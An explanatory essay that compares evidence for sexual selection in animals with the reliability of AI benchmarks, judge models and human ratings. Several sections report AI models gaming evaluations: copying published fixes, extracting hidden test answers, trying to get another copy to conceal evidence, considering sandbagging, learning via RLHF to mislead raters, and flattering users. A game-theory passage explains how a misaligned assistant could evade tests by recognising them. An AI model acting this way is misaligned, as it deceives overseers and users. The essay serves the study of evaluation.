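Selecting on the males' eye span also changed the females' preference. This suggests that the two traits share genes or that their genes are inherited together, as Lande's equations require. A preference fixed by some unrelated feature of the flies' eyesight should have stayed the same. Wilkinson and Reillo also looked in the field for signs that choosiness reduces females' survival or fertility, which in Lande's model would eliminate the preference. They found none, as females that gathered around males with wider eye spans did not carry fewer eggs and tended to be older.

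Further work on stalk-eyed flies suggests that male eye span is informative rather than arbitrary. Some males carry an X chromosome that ends up in more than half of their sperm, so most of their offspring are daughters. According to *Male eye span in stalk-eyed flies indicates genetic quality*, a wide eye span indicates genes that suppress this effect. When females outnumber males, sons have better mating prospects, so a female could gain by choosing a mate with those genes. In *Correlated responses to long-term artificial sexual selection in stalk-eyed flies*, Wilkinson, Amitin and Johns found that after 22 generations of breeding for eye span, the sex ratio of the offspring had also changed.

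Breeding experiments can therefore show that preference and display evolve together, but they can't show that the display is uninformative.

### What the pooled results say

Individual studies are often small, so biologists combine them in meta-analyses. In 1999 Anders Møller and Rauno Alatalo pooled studies of 22 species and found a weak correlation, 0.122, between a father's attractiveness and his offspring's survival. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the more attractive of two males will have the better-surviving offspring about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

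Prokop and colleagues (2012), in *Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than "good genes"*, combined 315 estimates from 90 studies of 55 species and separated the offspring's traits into three groups. The correlations below are converted from the paper's statistical scale.

| What the father's attractiveness predicts | Estimates | Average correlation | How often the more attractive of two fathers has the better offspring |
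|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring's survival, growth and reproduction | 145 | 0.01 | 50% |
| "Performance", such as immune function, condition, behaviour and adult size | 69 | 0.27 | 59% |
| Sons' sexual displays and other sexually selected traits | 101 | 0.40 | 63% |

Prokop and colleagues concluded that the results support Fisher's account and give only equivocal support to good genes. Fisher's process does require attractive fathers to have attractive sons, so the results could have contradicted it and did not. But sons would also inherit a display that indicated good genes, so the resemblance between fathers and sons does not clearly favor Fisher's account. Females may also invest more in the young of attractive males, which could make their sons more attractive, and only two of the studies on sons' attractiveness ruled this out.

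The average for survival, growth and reproduction is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from about −0.21 to 0.22, which includes Møller and Alatalo's 0.122. The later analysis did not find a small benefit, but it does not rule one out. Within the performance group, the correlation was clearest for immune function and condition, which may affect survival even if the studies of survival were too few or too varied to show it.

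Pollo and colleagues have since produced a much larger synthesis of 41 earlier meta-analyses, including both of these, with 7,428 estimates from 375 species. They went back to 243 of the original studies, mostly because different meta-analyses had recorded conflicting results for the same study. More conspicuous displays were associated with greater attractiveness, greater benefits and better condition. Displays that attracted mates more strongly were also more closely related to benefits and condition, which one would not expect if most displays were arbitrary.

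However, some of those benefits are weak evidence of quality because they include measures of reproductive success. An attractive male may leave more young because more females choose him, as in Kirkpatrick's model, or because they choose him earlier in the season. The relationship with condition is harder to explain this way. It also agrees with a 2001 meta-analysis, described by Gadagkar, of 122 sexually selected traits in 40 species, which found that males with larger ornaments or weapons, bigger bodies or more frequent courtship generally lived longer.

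Averages this small are vulnerable to selective publication. *Facultative adjustment of the offspring sex ratio* pooled tests of whether females have more sons when they mate with attractive males. The correlation was between 0.064 and 0.095, and it did not hold up once the analysis allowed for journals' apparent preference for positive results. Prokop and colleagues found no sign of this bias in their data, though they received only two unpublished studies when they asked researchers for them.

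### Mixed evidence in humans

Researchers can't assign human parents at random or breed people for a trait, so the human evidence is mostly correlational. Davis and Arnocky review studies of whether traits that people find attractive indicate good health or a strong immune system.

Men with deeper voices reported better health in one study and had more of a protective antibody in their saliva. Results for masculine faces conflict. One study linked them to fewer respiratory illnesses, while another linked them to better past health but worse health over the following ten weeks. Taller men responded better to a hepatitis B vaccine up to about six feet, beyond which the response declined. Another study, of well-fed Western men, found no relationship between height and immune markers.

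The preference for masculine faces also varies considerably between cultures. Davis and Arnocky take such variation as a sign that a trait probably does not reliably indicate health or good genes. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because people could value an informative trait more where disease is common.

They also point out that the theory under test can be made to fit any relationship between a costly trait and men's health. Growing the trait may damage a man's health, so a researcher can interpret poor health among men with the trait as evidence of its cost, and good health as evidence of their quality. If there is no relationship, the researcher can say that cost and quality balance out. To test whether a trait is informative, researchers need to decide beforehand which result would be evidence that it isn't.

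### Who has to prove what

How researchers interpret these results depends partly on which hypothesis they treat as the default. In Prokop's data, the margin of error for survival, growth and reproduction includes both zero and a small benefit, so the data neither refute nor establish the hypothesis that displays indicate good genes. Researchers who start from that hypothesis can therefore keep it, whereas Prum would have them turn to it only after both his null model and existing sensory biases, such as a general liking for bright colours, have failed to explain the preference.

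The human studies support his caution, because researchers often treated a plausible story about health as established without testing how the trait and health were connected. The stalk-eyed flies show the opposite danger, that a null model can survive only because nobody has yet measured the kind of quality that the display reveals. Fisher's process explained the results of the 1994 breeding experiment well, and those results alone gave no reason to reject it. The evidence that eye span indicates genetic quality came from the sex ratio of the offspring.

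### Counterparts for AI displays

An evaluator could ask a similar question about an AI display for each of the animal tests:

- Altering a widowbird's tail corresponds to changing an answer's length, tone or layout while keeping its content the same. Do raters or judge models then make different choices?
- Altering an animal's diet corresponds to making a model weaker or stronger in a known way, for example by training it on less or more data. Does its score change accordingly?
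- Rearing the offspring of different fathers alike corresponds to assigning high-scoring and low-scoring systems at random to the same work, with the same support. Do the high scorers get better results on measures that played no part in their scores?
- Breeding flies for eye span corresponds to comparing successive models that a developer has trained to score higher. Do evaluators' preferences shift along with the models, and do the models improve at work that nobody scored?

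## Experiments that change the test conditions

Andersson altered the widowbirds' tails without otherwise changing the birds. AI testers can similarly change a part of the test that shouldn't matter to a system with the skill being tested. Someone who can add fractions can add 3/8 and 1/4 as easily as 5/8 and 1/4. If a model's score falls when only the numbers change, part of the old score came from something other than the ability to add fractions.

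If every model loses about ten points when the test conditions change, the old scores were too high and would mislead a regulator who needs to know how capable the models are. A buyer choosing among the models could still use the old scores to rank them. But if some models lose far more than others, the ranking may change, and then the old scores would mislead the buyer too.

### New questions and new wording

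Early experiments of this kind used GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, wrote GSM1k, a new set of questions meant to match the old ones, and accuracy dropped. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists GSM1k among its matched controls, which are new tests that resemble the old ones as closely as possible. Also in 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by changing the numbers in GSM8K questions. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this can also lower scores.

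More recent experiments do the same with software tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a rerun of MaxxBench, which modifies 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE by changing either what the program has to do or the code the model starts from. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5, but with only 89 tasks that change could be due to chance.

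The changed tasks may simply be harder. A model that has learned a common convention from thousands of projects will tend to follow it even when a task asks for something unusual, such as lowercase file names, and a careful engineer might make the same mistake. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of memory, testers need to make the same kind of change to tasks the model can't have seen.

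### The same software under other names

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran such a control. They started from SWE-bench Verified, where each task asks a model to fix a bug in a public software project. These projects are so popular that their code and the fixes were probably in the models' training data. Human experts first checked what the models remembered by showing them only parts of each bug report and no code. For more than 65% of the tasks, each model supplied correct details it had not been given, and for more than 18%, it recalled parts of the actual fix or the hidden tests.

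The team then changed the tasks in four ways that left the bugs in place. They reworded the bug report, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the functions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what that code did.

| Model | Original tasks solved | After all four changes | Bug report reworded only | Names changed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% |
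| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 46.8% | 40.4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 44.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | not run | not run |

Changing the names accounted for most of the drop in scores, while rewording the report had little effect. A tester who had only paraphrased the questions would have concluded that these scores were sound.

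New names could also lower a score by making the code harder to understand, which is unrelated to memory. In one of the team's examples, QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite, which is less informative to a newcomer about what the code does. As a control for this, the team applied the same four changes to 110 tasks that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them both before and after the changes. If it had lost the same share of its successes as on the older tasks, about a quarter, it would have solved 14 or 15 after the changes.

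A gap of four or five tasks in one model is weak evidence, but the number of steps also points to memorization. The changes made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more steps on the old tasks and only 8% more on the new ones. Most of the extra steps on the old tasks were spent navigating the code.

The ranking hardly changed. DeepSeek-v4-Flash stayed far ahead of the two GPT models. GPT-5.4-mini went from 2.2 points ahead of GPT 5.1 to 0.6 points behind it, but both gaps are within the random error of a 500-task test.

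If the score did not fall after all four changes, that would show that the model did not need the familiar names and layout, but the model might still have memorised the fix. For example, one SWE-bench Verified fix makes a program skip a database lookup when the username is missing. A model that remembers this idea can apply it whatever the functions are called.

### Models that recite the test

Testers can also check whether a model reproduces test questions in its output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this with four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. It counts a question as leaked only if a model writes out the full question and reference answer word for word when neither was in its input.

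By this measure, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had memorised 96% of HumanEval (a set of short programming exercises), 85% of OpenBookQA (a science quiz) and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and less than 1% of GSM8K.

The researchers then counted every leaked question as wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

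This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. ERNIE's score on HumanEval fell from 100% to 3.7%, and its real ability is probably between the two. To lead the four on merit, it would have to be able to solve about 70% of the leaked questions it got right. ERNIE's recitation of the questions is strong evidence that they were in its training data, so its first place can't be trusted. But the adjusted average does not show that it is the worst of the four.

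A model may have seen the test even if it recites none of it. The strict rule misses questions the model learned in slightly different wording and answers it remembers without the question.

Similar signs appear in finished models. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task doesn't mention any. While solving tasks normally, it stated requirements found only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A judge model counted these cases, and some of the requirements may be good guesses, since singers' ranges in chorales are conventional. Guessing seems less likely to explain the ninefold increase between the two models.

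Some scores show little sign of help from memorised solutions. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tests university-level mathematical proofs, which human experts grade. A search found online solutions to some of its 272 problems, and five models scored only 0.017 higher on those problems than on the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper argues that the proofs are too long for models to pass by stitching together memorised fragments. This comparison is weaker evidence than changing a question and asking it again, because the two groups contain different problems. If the problems with published solutions were harder, their difficulty could have hidden an advantage from memory.

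*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checks new questions in another way, by testing whether models can guess the wording of the answer options. Three 2026 models guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on public benchmark questions. They still sometimes guessed correctly on the new questions, perhaps because the options follow a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove that a model has seen the question.

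### Tests that reject correct answers

Errors in the tests can make a score too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

The most common fault was that tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests call a function by a name that the description does not give, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

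About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) are faulty. An engineer who solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would therefore score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the models may have been closer to the limit of the test than to the limit of their ability.

OpenAI also found errors in the other direction. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a later version's release notes, which named a setting that the tests required. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

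Its audit would have missed most tests that are too lenient. Such tests accept wrong solutions, so o3 would usually have passed them, and their tasks would not have been among the 138. An evaluator who examines only the tasks that models fail will mostly find errors that make scores too low.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer set of longer coding tasks. It withdrew that advice in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks. This time the auditors also looked at tasks that models had passed. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a parallel review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The engineers said the main fault in 9.4% of all the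 tasks was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if they passed all the sound ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. Others may come from lucky guesses, memory, or answers the model found during the test.

Faulty questions also turn up outside coding. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. It revised 135 of the 350 and removed 12, according to a reference note in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks. The paper concluded that flawed questions and grading made models look substantially weaker than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the corrected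 questions at least once in four tries.

That figure probably overstates what a user would get from a single try. The same paper tested AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and they did not fully solve any. A corrected score measures how well models answer exam questions with known answers, and research problems may require other abilities.

*TestJack* (2026) points out that maintainers keep repairing coding benchmarks after release, so the number of passes depends on which version a tester used. A benchmark therefore needs a version number even if its current version has no errors, because two models with the same score may have taken slightly different tests.

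### Answers within reach

Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs that somebody fixed years ago. A model that can search the web or read the project's later history may find the published fix. Jain calls this reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task as intended. Jain's article, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, appears on the website of Cursor, which sells AI coding tools.

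An auditing model read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and classified 63% of the successful ones as copying the fix instead of working it out. After Cursor removed the repositories' later commit history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, a result the company had no commercial reason to publish.

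Copying may not explain the whole drop, because the blocked version of the test also prevented looking up documentation, which a programmer at work can do. Still, the auditor's reading of the attempts makes copying the more likely cause of most of the drop.

The restrictions also changed the order of the models. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages. The top three kept their places. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last, while Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth because its score barely changed, from 76.3% to 76.1%. The unrestricted ranking would therefore have badly misled a buyer choosing from the middle of the list, though not one choosing among the top three.

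*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed the later history from SWE-Bench Pro and found that scores fell by 6.9 points for Opus 4.6, 3.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4. Jain, however, found a change of less than one point for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark, even with the internet blocked. Jain says the size of the gap depends on the prompts, which could explain the disagreement, so there is probably no single figure for how much SWE-Bench Pro overstates a model's ability.

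The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions. When a model's score holds steady under restrictions such as blocking the internet, as Opus 4.6's did in Jain's experiment, we know the model was not relying on answers it found during the test. It could still have used answers it learned in training.

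### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses a plain harness so that it can compare models from different companies on equal terms.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI thought this was too low for a model that had finished a Pokémon game, and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves as a game went on. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI estimated that the average human tester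 scored 48%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) compares two harnesses on non-public games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for storing reasoning and summarising long conversations.

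| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting changed the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Keeping earlier reasoning apparently raised the score more than letting the model think longer at each move.

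Both figures are correct, because they describe different systems. The Provider Adapter's result is more useful to a company that will use Astra through OpenAI's own software, while someone comparing developers needs a harness that treats them alike. Comparisons that mix the two are misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% in its summary of results. According to TNW, many reports, including its own, compared that figure with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the plain harness. The like-for-like comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

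Both of Astra's results were the best anyone had achieved, so it kept first place when the harness changed. The change could still alter the order of other models, if some lose more than others when a harness discards their reasoning. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result. If a model scored the same in both, that would show that its skill at these games doesn't depend on how the software manages its memory. It might still do badly at work where the rules change or the goal is open, which ARC Prize says its games don't test.

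The choice of tasks can also decide a ranking. Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a test of robot control with 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models built specially for robots. The newsletter Understanding Robots looked at the individual results and found that Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but poorly on precise movements. With a couple more precision tasks, another model might have won. RoboDojo now lists agent-based systems like Astra separately.

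A score can stay the same under new wording and a new harness and still reflect an odd selection of tasks. Benchmark designers do not always justify such choices. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, slightly under half of which came with no argument or evidence that the test measured the ability it was claimed to measure.

### Three ways to count cheating

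METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

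METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out and 70% if they count as successes. Depending on the rule, tasks of that length are beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or within it.

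For the longest durations, the result is based on very few tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR says that excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all its data on several of the most informative long tasks.

Sol's rank among other models also depends on the rule for scoring cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, by METR's usual method, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of both.

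None of the three rules measures what Sol could do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates it, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if no shortcut had existed. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating overestimates it if models cheat more on tasks they cannot solve.

METR did not consider any of the results robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

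If all three rules had given about the same horizon, readers would know that detected cheating hardly affected it. They would still have to trust that METR had caught most of the cheating.

### Models that recognise a test

Weak elicitation, like the plain harness that made GPT-5.6 Sol look poor at games, lowers a score by accident. A score can also mislead because the system behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, and some smartphones run faster during common benchmarks.

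An AI model can do something similar without anyone planning it. In one of Jain's cases, a model found that an old bug no longer occurred in a newer copy of the program, inferred that somebody had already fixed it, and looked for the fix. Recognising the situation raised its chance of passing. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment to a substantial degree.

A model that recognizes a test could also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces Claude 3.7's reasoning in an early case. The model had information suggesting that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It considered giving some wrong answers, then decided that the real test might be whether it followed instructions, and answered correctly. This is evidence that a model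 can consider underperforming on purpose, but a single case can't show how often models do so.

A change in visible misbehaviour is also hard to interpret. Sol's cheating was obvious, and OpenAI had reported other incidents to METR, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR took some comfort from this, since it suggests that more serious problems would come to light too. But if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would not know whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

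### How much a clean test record proves

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to work out what testers can learn from a system that may adapt to them. Their argument applies to any system that behaves as if it were choosing strategically, as the diesel cars did, even if it has no desires or understanding.

In their example, a company plans to test a coding assistant 1,000 times and then use it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is "misaligned", meaning here that it would deliberately insert security flaws into the code it writes. The company will release the assistant only if the tests reveal no flaw.

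Suppose first that a misaligned assistant inserts a flaw in 1% of its answers, at random. It would pass all 1,000 tests only about once in 23,000 attempts. An aligned assistant always passes, so the likelihood ratio for passing all of them is about 23,000, and the company can be almost certain that the assistant is safe.

Suppose that a misaligned assistant cannot tell a test from real use and chooses the rate that gets the most flaws into released code. If it inserts flaws at rate *p*, it passes every test with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ and, once released, inserts 10,000 × *p* flaws on average. At a rate of 1 in 100, it would almost never be released. At 1 in 10,000, it would be released 90% of the time but would then insert only one flaw on average. The chance of release multiplied by the average number of flaws after release is largest when *p* is 1/1,001, which gives the assistant a 37%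 chance of release and about 10 flaws afterwards.

A clean record now has a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, so it lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to 27%. Doubling the number of tests would leave a misaligned assistant's chance of passing at 37%, because the assistant would halve its rate of flaws. The extra tests would still reduce harm, because the assistant would also produce half as many flaws after release.

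If the assistant can recognise every test, it can behave well in all of them and insert flaws only after release. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and no number of tests will help. Even without recognising tests, the assistant can behave well until it sees something that could not occur in a test. Kovařík and colleagues show that if real use often contains such signs, adding tests can have no effect on the chance of catching the assistant.

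These simplified models assume that a misaligned system cares only about what happens after release. The practical conclusion is that testers should make tests hard to distinguish from real use. The experiments with renamed code and blocked internet access serve a different purpose. They remove familiar cues and published answers but may leave other signs of a test.

Kovařík and colleagues observe that tests of ability can still set a lower limit on what a system can do, though not an upper limit, even when the system can recognise every test. If a system solves a hard problem without copying the answer, it has the ability, whatever its reasons for using it. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to bring it out, or it may have held back. To rule out a dangerous ability, a regulator therefore needs both a low score and evidence that the testers gave the system suitable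 tools and that the system did not hold back.

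## Experiments and records on human raters and judge models

A program can check whether a patch passes its tests, but deciding which of two pieces of advice is better takes a human rater or a judge model. Developers then train their models to produce the answers these evaluators prefer. Those preferences are evidence of quality only if evaluators tend to prefer the better answer. Researchers can test this most directly with questions whose right answers they know and the evaluators do not.

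### Judge models grading their own answers

Earlier studies found that judge models favour their own answers, and that larger models do so more. This preference may be bias, or it may be deserved because larger models write better answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two explanations in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* They used 11 open models as judges and three benchmarks: MATH500 (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions of fact) and MBPP+ (short programs). Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models. The answers carried no names, and each pair appeared in both orders because order alone can change a verdict.

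The team measured judging accuracy on questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. Models that did well at a task also judged it well, with a correlation of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. Most of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to one of these MATH500 questions, that answer was right 97% of the time.

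Qwen judged much less accurately when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. It still chose its own answer in 86% of these cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

Both high figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose that only one answer is right on each of 100 questions, Qwen's on 96 and a weaker rival's on 4. If Qwen always picks its own answer when it is right, and still picks it 86% of the time when it is wrong, it chooses itself about 99 times and is right in nearly 97% of those choices. The rival gets credit for fewer than one of its four correct answers.

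Suppose instead that the rival is exactly as good as Qwen, with each right on 50 of the 100 questions. If Qwen judged the same way, it would pick its own answer on 93 of them. So a judge model that grades much weaker models accurately can still be badly misleading when it grades models as good as itself.

The 86% does not prove that Qwen favours its answers because it wrote them, since a model that has got a problem wrong may prefer the same mistake from any author. To test this, researchers would have to show the judge the same wrong answers in other models' words. The verdict is equally unreliable either way. The rate fell when models reasoned step by step before the verdict, and it was lowest in models trained to reason at length.

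These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's leading models make few mistakes on such benchmarks, so the percentages are out of date. The underlying difficulty probably remains, because newer models still get harder questions wrong and will have trouble recognising those errors. Chen and colleagues also cite a demonstration in which a "model" reached top win rates with automatic judges by giving every question the same output, an arbitrary display unrelated to any of them.

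### Training that raises approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing.

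The team used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program that had to pass a set of tests. The team recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 student programmers to judge the programs, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training.

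| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

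The accuracy of the answers barely improved. With the second kind of reward, people accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. If about half the model's answers were right, people approved wrong answers more often than right ones, so their approval had become evidence that an answer was wrong.

The trained models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. The student programmers wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so a program could fail on harder inputs without their noticing.

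Later work by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, considerably weakens this result. They examined the code and found that the training software cut off each story near its beginning, so for 86% to 88% of the questions the model had too little of the story to work out the answer. The reward model never saw the story. Training could therefore teach the question-answering model to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

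Chandna and his co-authors switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the full story. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on other details of the setup.

The rerun covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges, so nobody has measured whether the corrected model's remaining errors are more convincing to people. The 2024 paper's first author says the reward model was deliberately not given the story, because human judges in earlier research had not had the whole text either. The paper does not mention this.

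Training on approval can thus improve quality when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it. If either condition fails, the model may only be able to raise its reward by giving more persuasive answers. Chandna and his co-authors still think this danger is plausible for future models, and they do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

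*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a judge model instead of human raters. It trained a model on the judge's answers to questions about the model's solutions, such as whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose strongly at first, but after much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to produce formulaic text that got a "yes" for wrong solutions. The collapse did not happen when the judge had the correct answers to 1% of the training questions, so a small amount of checking may be enough to prevent it.

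Checking one question in a hundred is practical in mathematics or programming, but it doesn't help when nobody knows the right answer, which is the case for much of what chatbots do. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating of 5, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

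### Flattery

Researchers can compare advice about a quarrel with what most people would say, even though there is no correct answer to check it against. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly, choosing only posts where readers had voted against the writer. Eleven AI models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases on average.

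The Decoder gives the example of somebody who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was acceptable. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to see how people respond to such answers. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which most forum readers had blamed the writer, and imagined themselves as that writer. Half of the AI answers they saw approved of what the writer had done. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the team had set either to flatter them or not to.

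In the first experiment, people who got flattering answers were 62% more convinced that they had been right and 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the second, the differences were 25% and 10%. In both experiments they also rated the quality of the answers 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in the journal version, published in *Science*, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

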